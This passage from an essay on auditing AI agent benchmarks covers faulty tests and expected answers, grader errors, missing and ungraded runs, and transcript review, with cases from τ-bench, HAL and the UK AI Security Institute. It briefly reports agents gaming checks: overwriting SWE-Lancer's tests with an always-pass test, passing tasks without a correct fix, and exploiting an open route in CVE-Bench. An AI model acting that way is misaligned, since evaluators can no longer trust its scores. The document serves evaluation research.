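The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in at least 59.4% of these problems. That is a share of the problems o3 found hard, and it would be wrong to quote it for the whole benchmark. The audit establishes faults in

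0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 problems, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%.

About 49 of the 82 have overly strict tests. In one, from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests can run. About 26 others have tests for functionality that is missing from the description. For example, one developer's change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, and the benchmark tests for all three but describes only one.

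The figure of 16.4% is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. For tests that reject correct solutions, it is probably not far below the true share, since o3 could hardly have solved such problems consistently. But tests that accept wrong solutions would make a problem easier and so tend to keep it out of the audit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, and 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

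An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so further progress on the benchmark would soon have depended on passing faulty problems, which an agent can do by luck or from memory of the original fix.

### Errors in experts' answers

Writing new questions for a benchmark avoids the problem of borrowed tests, but experts also make mistakes. FrontierMath consists of original problems by professional mathematicians, and code checks the model's answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

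The final count was higher, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that the corrections followed a human review, so they weren't just the AI reviewer's opinion. But Epoch's changelog doesn't separate wrong answers from badly stated questions, so 42% is not the share of wrong expected outcomes.

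Some of these problems take a specialist several days, so deriving every answer a second time is slow, and few people can notice a mistake. OpenAI observes that flaws in evaluations have become easier to detect because stronger models can now inspect tasks and tests in depth. Epoch's review is an example.

Many audits start from a system's failures because wrong expected outcomes are common among them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents, looked at questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper acknowledges that this does not measure the error rate of the whole benchmark.

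Checking a random sample of tasks can measure how often expected outcomes are wrong. *SALUS* (2026) manually reviewed a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. It found errors in 68 of them, or 34%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. BIRD's maintainers had published an update in November 2025 after their own manual review, but the update left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

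BIRD used two annotators, much like the procedure of deriving every outcome twice. According to Zhu and colleagues, the weak point was that BIRD didn't fully verify the queries on which both annotators agreed. Shared mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in those queries.

Finding errors is least disruptive before release, when no published score depends on them. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional simulated users, ran the reference solution for each task to confirm that it worked. It also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. A person using the same kinds of tools as the agents also completed selected tasks that every model had failed.

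### Correct work that graders rejected

A grader can return the wrong verdict even when the task is sound. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. They asked whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected acceptable work, or the task had been impossible.

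Two language models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people, who saw neither the models' labels nor each other's, then labelled 104 of the runs. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. The labels for the other 46 runs come only from the two models.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Acceptable work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
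|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong verdicts. In one WebArena run, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected its answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, one agent ran into a search engine error and then a test designed to block automated visitors.

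The error rates for individual benchmarks are rough estimates. For example, WorkArena's result of no errors would still occur about one time in 20 if 12% of its failures were wrong.

Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, their audit could not find false passes. It therefore can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall, since false passes could offset the false failures.

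### Agents that do nothing

A tester can check a grader for false passes without reading real runs by giving it a *known-answer control*, a run whose correct verdict is known beforehand. The easiest control to make is a run by an agent that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, which grades customer-service agents mainly by the final state of the database. Their agent returned empty responses and passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The airline suite contains many requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass these tasks. Such tasks made up only 6% of the retail suite.

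The ticket should not change in these runs, so the database check is correct in that sense, but a pass is supposed to show that the agent understood the rules. The refund suite has the same weakness. Of its four requests around the deadline, an agent that does nothing passes one and an agent that refunds everybody passes three. The tester could require an agent to pass both the 5 April request, made on the last day for a refund, and the 6 April request, made one day too late. Both trivial agents would then fail this requirement.

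The test on τ-bench was part of a larger assessment, in which Zhu and colleagues compiled the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers two requirements for a meaningful score. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

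Some of the problems were large enough to make the scores meaningless. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, the tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

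OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated one agent's success in its browser section by 28 points, because changes to live websites had broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

The checklist recommends publishing the scores of trivial agents to show how much of a score requires no ability. It also recommends an automatic solver that carries out the reference solution for each task. If that solver fails, either the task or the grader is broken. A suspiciously high pass rate should also be investigated. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing one kind of attack during trial runs because they could reach a target server by a route that the designers had left open. After Zhu and colleagues closed the route, success rates fell by 10%.

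### Putting faults into the grader

Known-answer controls show whether a grader's verdict is right, but a grader can return the right verdict and still do damage while grading. Chen therefore combines three controls with five *invariants*, properties that a grader must have on every task.

The invariants concern the environment in which the agent worked, which for the refund agent is the shop's database:

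1. Calling the grader must not change the environment.
2. Two calls on the same finished run must return the same verdict and leave the environment in the same state.
3. The verdict must not depend on the order in which the harness grades the runs.
4. If the grader hits an error halfway through, it must restore the environment and report the error.
5. After the session ends, the environment must still be as the agent left it, and the record of the run must contain no extra actions.

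The controls concern the verdict itself:

1. The grader must fail a run that accomplishes nothing, and a run in which the agent says the right words without making the required changes.
2. It must pass the reference solution.
3. It must pass an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer.

To test whether these eight checks work, Chen put faults into a grader, a technique software testers call mutation testing. The faults fell into seven classes, each with several variants. Chen tried 21 variants on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and on a small artificial domain written for the purpose.

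| Fault in the grader | Invariants that detected it | Controls that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Restores the database only if grading succeeds | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | 1, 2, 4, 5 | none |
| Lets earlier gradings affect the verdict | 3 | none |
| Always returns a pass | none | 1 |
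| Ignores the database | none | 1 |
| Accepts only one exact form of the answer | none | 3 |

The table shows why a tester needs both invariants and controls. A grader that passes every run can leave the database clean, so no invariant detects it. The controls can't detect a grader that gives them the correct verdicts but whose grades depend on the order of the runs.

The 21 variants and three targets gave 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen could not show that the altered grader behaved differently from the original. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarms.

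All three misses involved the same variant, a grader that suppresses its own errors. The fourth invariant is supposed to cover errors, but it applies only when a grader reports one. This variant reported none, so the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Anyone who uses such checks should investigate a "not applicable" result before treating it as harmless.

Chen wrote all the faulty variants, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. Faults from another source may be harder to detect, as Kadu and colleagues found with their corrupted records. The two parts of τ-bench also share one grader, so the experiment covers only one grader in real use.

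None of the eight checks can show that an expected outcome is correct. If the builder's reference solution is a refusal on 2 April, her grader will pass it, and the second control will not detect an error.

### A grader that left the right answer behind

One of the seven faults was real. Before Chen repaired it, τ-bench's grader changed the database and did not restore it. For example, suppose a tester has corrected the refund agent's fixture for 2 April, so that the expected outcome is now a refund, but the agent still refuses.

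1. The agent ends the conversation, and the refunds table is empty.
2. The grader computes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
3. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution, which adds the refund.
4. It computes a second hash, sees that the two differ, and correctly returns a fail.
5. It stops there, so the refund from the reference solution stays in the database.
6. A harness that grades the run again later finds the refund and returns a pass.

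The official τ-bench software uses the verdict from step 4 and never reads the database again, so the fault does not affect its scores. Chen's harness graded each run separately after the session had ended, so it read the wrong state. Chen describes this as a fault in how the two programs fit together. The error required both τ-bench's unsafe grader and the second reading by Chen's harness.

The harness had recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs in the retail part of the benchmark. Chen couldn't reproduce the runs, because the company that served the models offered no way to fix their versions or their randomness. But the harness had stored every tool call, so Chen repeated those calls on a clean database and graded the result. The corrected success rate was 65.5%. 1,244 runs changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass.

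Two comparisons suggest that this reconstruction is accurate. All 33,402 tool results matched the stored ones character for character. The verdicts also stayed the same for 137 runs that had ended at the step limit without reaching the faulty code.

The correction also changed which agents came out on top.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Recorded rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
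| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

The top two agents were only 0.3 points apart in the recorded scores, so there was no clear leader. After the correction, the two leading Qwen agents are too close to name a winner, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is clearly behind both. The comparison covers only 30 tasks, so it is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

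Zhu and colleagues had assessed the same benchmark a year earlier and recorded no vulnerabilities in its implementation. This fault does not contradict them for the official software, which uses only the first verdict. But it shows the limits of reviewing a benchmark against a list, because the fault becomes visible only when someone runs the grader and then looks at the database, or grades the same run twice. Neither check needs a model, a person or a second implementation, and Chen recommends that every harness do both automatically whenever its code changes.

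The full method is harder to apply to other benchmarks. Chen tried it on AppWorld, a benchmark by a different team, and could not get a valid result. The second control needs the end state that the reference solution produces, but AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run, and an outside program can't rebuild it from the log. Three of the 21 held-out tasks seemed usable at first but were false positives. A team that wants outsiders to test its grader should let them create a fresh environment, read its state, run the reference solution and call the grader separately.

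### Graders that are consistent but wrong

When the grader is a language model, a natural check is to ask it twice and compare the verdicts. This is Chen's second invariant, and it doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. In Im's study of customer-service agents on τ²-bench, a model that read the transcripts repeated its verdict in 98.2% of 2,160 runs. It agreed with the benchmark's comparison of end states in only 56.2%. Either grader can be wrong, and at least one of them is wrong when they disagree.

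The runs that people labelled included 11 forbidden database changes. In one case, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a booking that the agent was not allowed to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed the run. The grader passed at least 10 of the 11 cases, even when it had the policy document or the complete transcript. A stronger model still passed six when used as the grader.

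With the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also rejected most of the runs that people had judged correct. A test using only the forbidden changes would have missed those errors. A tester who wants to use a model to grade refunds should therefore give it both incorrect and correct runs as known-answer controls, including politely worded refunds after the deadline and blunt but correct refusals, and report its error rate on each kind separately.

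## What must be checked in the raw outputs before a score is read?

Known-answer controls show whether a grader returns the right verdict on the runs it receives. A score can still be wrong if some runs never reach the grader, or if a network failure leaves an empty answer that the grader marks as the agent's mistake. The percentage looks normal in both cases, so the tester has to check the records behind it. The tester should start by counting the records, which is quick, and can leave reading transcripts, which takes the most work, until the counts are right.

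### Accounting for every planned run

Before the first run, the tester lists every planned run by system, fixture and repeat number. Afterwards, she matches the list against the stored records and gives each planned run exactly one status:

- *Passed* or *failed*: the grader returned a verdict.
- *Ungraded*: the run finished, but the grader returned no verdict.
- *Errored*: the run or its grading stopped with an error.
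- *Missing*: there is no record of the run.

The numbers of completed, failed and skipped runs must add up to the number of planned runs. Few research teams publish these counts. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, reports why some runs received no score. Eight agents attempted 32 tasks three times each, giving 768 scored runs. Another 414 runs were not scored. In 215 of these, the model provider's interface kept failing despite retries, and in 108 the infrastructure cancelled the run. A further 26 ended in other errors or had no usable verdict, and the remaining 65 were valid runs beyond the three each agent needed per task.

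With surplus runs, someone could keep whichever ones passed. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs will pass at least one of two runs 84% of the time. *Accelerate Bench* kept the three most recent valid runs, selecting them only by completion time and run status, not score.

Readers can sometimes detect missing runs from a published score. On *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, each model makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks. If all 180 attempts are graded, the pass rate must be a multiple of 1/180, or about 0.56 percentage points. One model's published rate falls between two of these multiples, so it must be based on fewer attempts, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many.

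### When missing runs decide the ranking

Suppose a shop compares two refund agents and plans 200 runs for each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 120 | 126 |
| Failed | 60 | 70 |
| Missing | 20 | 4 |
| Pass rate over completed runs | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Pass rate with missing runs as failures | 60% | 63% |
| Lowest and highest possible pass rate | 60% to 70% | 63% to 65% |

A leads if the shop ignores the missing runs, and B leads if it counts them as failures. To see what the data alone can establish, let N be the number of planned runs, P the number of passes and U the number of runs whose verdict is unknown. If none of the unknown runs would have passed, the pass rate is P/N. If all of them would have passed, it is (P + U)/N. The pass rate over all planned runs must therefore lie in the interval

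[P/N, (P + U)/N].

B's interval lies entirely inside A's, so either system could be ahead. A's lead over B could be anything from 60 − 65 = −5 points to 70 − 63 = +7 points. If A would have passed at least 11 of its 20 missing runs, it leads regardless of the results of B's four missing runs. If A would have passed five or fewer, B leads. If A would have passed six to ten, the order can also depend on B's missing runs.

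*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the method to the economist Charles Manski, who in 1989 proposed analysing incomplete data without assuming anything about why some are missing. The width of the interval then equals the missing share, which is 10 points for A and 2 for B. Shanshan Gao and Liyi Zhou brought score bounds to interactive agent benchmarks in a May 2026 paper, according to a summary on the research site ScienceToStartup. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional design work, applies the same idea to quality scores with missing parts. It also bounds the difference between two systems, as shown here for A and B.

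Leaving out missing runs amounts to assuming that they would have passed as often as the completed ones, which is often false. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that empty responses can come from slow connections, rate limits or safety refusals. A rate limit might affect any request, but a safety refusal depends on the content of the task. Missing runs may also be slower than completed ones. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, describes an experiment that was halted partway and later finished. The success rates at the halt differed from the final ones. This could be because the halt cut off the slower runs, though the paper says that two snapshots can't establish the cause.

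When few runs are missing, the choice of counting rule hardly changes the overall pass rate. *Harness or Model?* planned 800 runs and recorded 380 passes, 404 failures, seven timeouts and one code change that could not be applied, while eight runs never received a grade. The overall pass rate is 48.5% if only passes and failures count, 48.0% if every graded run counts, and 47.5% if all planned runs count. But seven of the eight ungraded runs belonged to one agent configuration, so even a few missing runs can matter for a single configuration's score on a leaderboard.

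The bounds account only for the missing runs, not for the uncertainty from having just 200 fixtures. With that many fixtures, each pass rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so B's three-point lead would be weak evidence even if no run were missing. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that close ranks in public agent evaluations often don't support naming a winner between two systems. The best remedy for missing runs is to repeat them under the same rule for both systems.

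### Which failures count against the agent

Evaluations also need a rule for scoring runs that end in an error, and benchmarks treat timeouts differently. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on spreadsheets, excludes runs that hit its 60-minute limit. *Accelerate Bench* counts timeouts as failures. On Terminal-Bench, the grader checks whatever the agent had done by the deadline, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of graded timed-out runs passed.

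If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, fails 10 and times out in 40, its pass rate is 50% if timeouts count as failures and 83% if they are excluded. Excluding them raises the score of an agent that is slow on tasks it might have failed. I would count a timeout as a failure unless the log shows that the test machine caused the delay.

Provider and infrastructure errors are less clearly the agent's responsibility, but *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents in business workflows, counts them as unsuccessful. *Benchmarks as Software* removes them before analysing Terminal-Bench runs, where they make up about 27% of the runs. Leaving out that many runs would make the bounds on the score about 27 points wide. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of regulated customer service, repeated runs only after network failures, so a bad verdict could never trigger another attempt.

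How a refusal should be counted depends on the claim the score has to support. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer-science benchmark, counted two runs as failures because the provider of Gemini 4 Argon refused them. That is reasonable for someone choosing an agent to use, because a refused task doesn't get done. It would be a mistake in a test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because a model that refuses may still have the ability. When either approach could be justified, evaluators can report both scores. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, lists its two refusals and the effect of counting them as failures.

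The wrong rule for excluding runs can make the weakest system appear to be the best. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that the original software treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retries them up to three times, then drops the run. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, the highest of 11 models. When those outputs were counted as failures, it scored 28.7%, the lowest. Of its 150 airline runs, 75 ended with an empty response.

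Some models scored slightly higher under the stricter rule, which is impossible on identical runs, so the two sets of scores must come from separate runs. But chance differences between the runs can't explain a drop of 64.6 points. The stronger models' scores changed little, so a tester who checked the rule only on those models would probably have missed the problem.

Counting every malformed output as the agent's failure can also be unfair. Yano and colleagues later found that an instruction inherited from τ-bench, to produce output in JSON, a structured format, led Kimi-K3 to send customers JSON instead of ordinary sentences. The model may deserve a higher score than it received, and the team plans to remove the instruction.

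Simulated customers also make mistakes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports a review of all 1,910 exchanges with its simulated user, in which 11% of the user's decisions were judged wrong. Runs with errors were excluded only from the measures those errors affected. Recomputing the scores without these exclusions changed none of them by more than 0.8 points, so readers can trust these results even if they disagree with the exclusion rule.

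All these rules belong in the frozen suite. *DRAFT-Bench* changed its exclusion rule after the outcomes were known, and disclosed the change. For each excluded case, it used the first new attempt under the original configuration, even when that attempt failed and a later one succeeded. Always using the first new attempt limits the room for choosing favourable results, but a rule written in advance would have avoided any question of whether the outcomes influenced the exclusions.

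### Signs of trouble in the log

Short scripts can search the logs for most faults that distort a score. The rules in the table below would suit a test of the refund agent.

| Check | What it looks like in the log | Rule to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | A final answer with no text and no tool call | A failure if the model returned it, a rerun if the connection broke |
| Truncated output | The model stopped at a length limit, or its last sentence breaks off | A failure if customers would face the same limit, otherwise a rerun of every system with a higher limit |
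| Unparsable output | An error while reading the answer, or a verdict that matches no allowed option | The same repairs for every system, then a failure if the agent produced it and an error if the grader did |
| Refusal | Stock phrases of apology, or a policy warning from the provider | A separate count, then a failure or an unknown result depending on the claim |
| Tool or network failure | "Command not found", rate-limit errors or lost connections | A fixed number of reruns, chosen without looking at the verdict |
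| Duplicate | Two records for the same system, fixture and repeat number | Keep the first valid run |
| Wrong version | A model name, prompt or grader version that differs from the frozen one | Exclude the run and repeat it |
| Grader never ran | A score of zero with no verdict or grader output behind it | Mark as ungraded, then grade the saved end state |

Truncation is easy to mistake for inability. Researchers have disputed, for instance, whether output limits explain the failures of reasoning models on long puzzles.

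A cluster of zeros with the same error message suggests a fault in the test. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate their own running time, found that 14 of 47 programs submitted for one benchmark scored zero because they failed to build. The files had lost their proper dates, and a Python packaging tool that many agents used rejects files dated before 1980. The researchers set every date to 1 January 2000 and regraded the programs.

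Late grading needs its own check. For 61 runs, *AgentTime* had no sealed copy of the agent's final files, so the researchers graded the files left on the machine. Two other runs had both versions and their scores matched, which is reassuring but very little evidence for the 61. For a different benchmark, the researchers replaced the judge model and regraded all 19 graded runs with the new one, so all the scores came from the same grader.

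Evaluation software can also turn a missing measurement into a zero. If the recorder never captured an agent's tool calls, the software may count the empty field as zero calls. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks such results as unscored, leaves them out of the average and reports how many there are. When this software can't parse a model judge's verdict, it records an error instead of a zero.

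The same software computes a hash over the model, data, prompts, metrics and settings, so a tester can see whether two scores came from the same configuration. Results can still differ when the hashes match, because the model's answers can vary from run to run, but a different hash shows that the configuration changed. Without such a record, a disagreement between scores may be impossible to explain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* because papers report different numbers for the same model on the same benchmark. The difference could come from the scaffold, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the grader, and readers often can't tell which.

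### Credit for empty outputs

Empty outputs can raise a score even when they are counted. For example, τ-bench's database check passed an agent that did nothing. Model judges also sometimes give credit for work that does not exist.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, ran 42 models on 233 tasks and found that their model judge sometimes gave points for empty outputs, for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance, and for runs without the required files. They wrote fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and gave the flagged runs, with their transcripts and final files, to a judge from a different model family. They changed a score to zero if the second judge found no support for it. This removed 143 positive scores across 9,218 runs.

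That is only about 1.6% of the runs, but the effect on an individual model depends on how many of them were its own. The audit could only lower scores because it did not look for good work that the judge had wrongly rejected, so the corrected scores may be too low. Checking that the required file exists would catch some of these errors before any model reads the run.

### Half the runs never reached the grader

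A clear recent example of ungraded runs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a shared infrastructure for evaluating agents (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

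Liu examined the published records and found a different cause. τ-bench computes a score only when the conversation formally ends, either because the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually finished its work, sent the customer one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored a score of zero.

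The grader had checked 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. To grade the rest, Liu replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's hardly changed, so the 13-point gap between them closed.

Bounds for the missing runs would have given an early warning. Generalist had a pass rate of 30% with about 49% of runs ungraded, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%. Excluding the ungraded runs would not have solved the problem. Generalist passed about 59% of its graded runs (30 / 51), which would have put it about 15 points ahead of Tool-Calling, but only about a quarter of the ungraded runs passed after regrading. The graded runs were a poor sample because whether a run was graded depended on how its conversation ended.

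Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The database check passes these whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, but that weakness affects both scaffolds alike. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 ungraded runs that passed these tasks contained the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

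The scaffolds tied overall after the regrading, but Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, and the order reversed for only one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had between 40 and 82 Generalist runs, too few to settle the smaller differences. The scaffolds also differ in their step limits and in how they present the airline's policy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generality on scores.

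The regrading seems sound. Liu reran the grader at the recorded end of each conversation and reproduced the stored score for all 1,951 graded records. Replaying only the agent's own actions gave the same score as the stored one for 97% of Tool-Calling's graded runs and 84% of Generalist's. Almost all of Generalist's mismatches were runs that HAL had recorded as passes but that failed on replay, so the method may slightly understate Generalist's success.

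### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

Liu found two more errors in HAL's records. The leaderboard lists what each run cost. Its software recorded some model calls twice, once in an outer wrapper and once in the call inside it, and the program that added up the costs counted both. Reported model usage was exactly double the correct amount in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For one run with Claude Opus 4.1, the leaderboard listed $149.98 instead of $74.99, and either would be a believable price for 50 tasks.

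Because only some costs were doubled, the error could change how the agents ranked on cost and make one look more expensive than another that cost just as much. To find this fault, a tester can add up the costs of the outermost calls only and compare the sum with the reported total. A reported total of exactly twice that sum is hard to explain any other way.

HAL also recorded some of the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, a design that also left stray refunds in Chen's database. The environment adds every action to one list, and HAL stored that list as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the stored list contained the complete correct solution.

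These records include the grader's actions, so anyone who used them to study how agents behave would partly have been studying the grader. Removing those actions is not simple, because they appear in the middle of some records and at the end of others. Liu's first audit checked only the end and missed 73 runs, which a later correction added. The environment should therefore record, as each action happens, whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took it.

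### A regrade that ran in the wrong environment

Regrading saved runs can introduce errors, even though it is the obvious way to keep old results comparable when a benchmark changes its grader. Liu found this by trying it with four versions of τ²-bench's software.

The worst failure affected telecom tasks recorded without a simulated customer. The regrading command identifies such recordings by the agent's name. Four files used a closely related name that the command did not recognise, so it rebuilt the environment without the customer-side tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, and the command printed a warning each time but still returned a pass rate. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in the worst case from 99% to 17%. A similar file with a recognised name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

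Deliberate changes to a benchmark can also alter its rankings. One release revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction, and two models swapped places. The release notes listed the changes but did not warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When the maintainers later changed the banking tasks, they published a warning and scores from before and after. That change moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

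A regrade should therefore start with runs whose verdicts ought to stay the same. The program should stop once differences between the replayed and stored results of tool calls pass a set limit. Liu also recommends naming the grader version beside every score and publishing a list of the verdicts that changed.

### Publishing the counts

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. According to the paper, a HAL maintainer replied on 7 October that the team had reproduced all three, and the leaderboard now carries notes about them. The note on the airline tasks describes Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The stored numbers had not changed by 3 November. τ²-bench's maintainers had not answered by then, so the findings about regrading rest on Liu's published scripts and another programmer's proposed fix.

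People could find all these errors because HAL and τ²-bench publish their code and records. Leaderboards that publish only scores can contain the same errors, but outsiders can't find them. Liu suggests that each score should at least appear with the percentage of runs that were graded. Most readers who saw "30%, with 51% graded" would not have drawn any conclusions about general-purpose agents.

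*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) reports a similar figure, the number of scored records divided by the number expected. It also counts records and judgements separately. Each of its 186 records covers one agent on one task, and each of its 484 paired judgements covers one aspect of a record's quality. The 236 judgements sent for review are 49% of all judgements, and dividing them by the number of records would give a meaningless 127%.

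Official guidance is still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a first draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. In July, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources for the additional problems of testing agents. The practices in the NIST draft are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so they can't oblige a leaderboard to publish its graded share. Readers who want that number have to ask for it or compute it from the records.

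### Reading 6,390 transcripts

Even if the grader processed every run, the agent may not have attempted the task. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a review of 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations. Nine models had each made 10 attempts at each of 71 tasks. In these tasks, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text and enter it through a "submit" tool.

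The reviewers first read a sample of failed attempts by hand, then wrote programs to measure how common the problems were. Counting the messages in each transcript revealed a serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from the model B4 were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent these refusals through the submit tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

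In the results, each of these attempts looked like a failure to solve the task. The institute concluded that it could not judge B4's ability on tasks the model had not attempted. The count of tool calls would also have revealed the problem, since the attempts averaged 85 submissions, more than any sensible attempt needs.

The reviewers found less obvious faults through other counts. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold is designed for a call in nearly every message. Some had stopped working on the task and were writing long summaries or asking a user for help. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to "high". Transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model could have meant a lucky guess or a broken grader, so the reviewers looked for these and found none.

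The refusal rates come from models released between February 2024 and May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The review also had no fixed procedure for choosing which transcripts to read by hand. It used a language model to label messages in a subset of runs and did not check those labels against human judgement. The lengths, repeated phrases and tool counts are sufficient evidence about B4 without those labels.

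### Automated scanners and their errors

Programs can count messages, but they can't easily recognise that an agent has found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for such problems in July 2026. Each scanner is a language model with instructions to look for one kind of flaw:

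- *Ground truth access*: the agent can reach the answer without doing the task.
- *Answer format ambiguity*: the task doesn't say precisely what form the answer should take.
- *Guessing*: the agent could plausibly pass by guessing.
- *Tool failure*: a broken tool or environment stops the agent.

People checked 742 of the scanners' results. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of flawed transcripts that a scanner flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound transcripts that it leaves unflagged.

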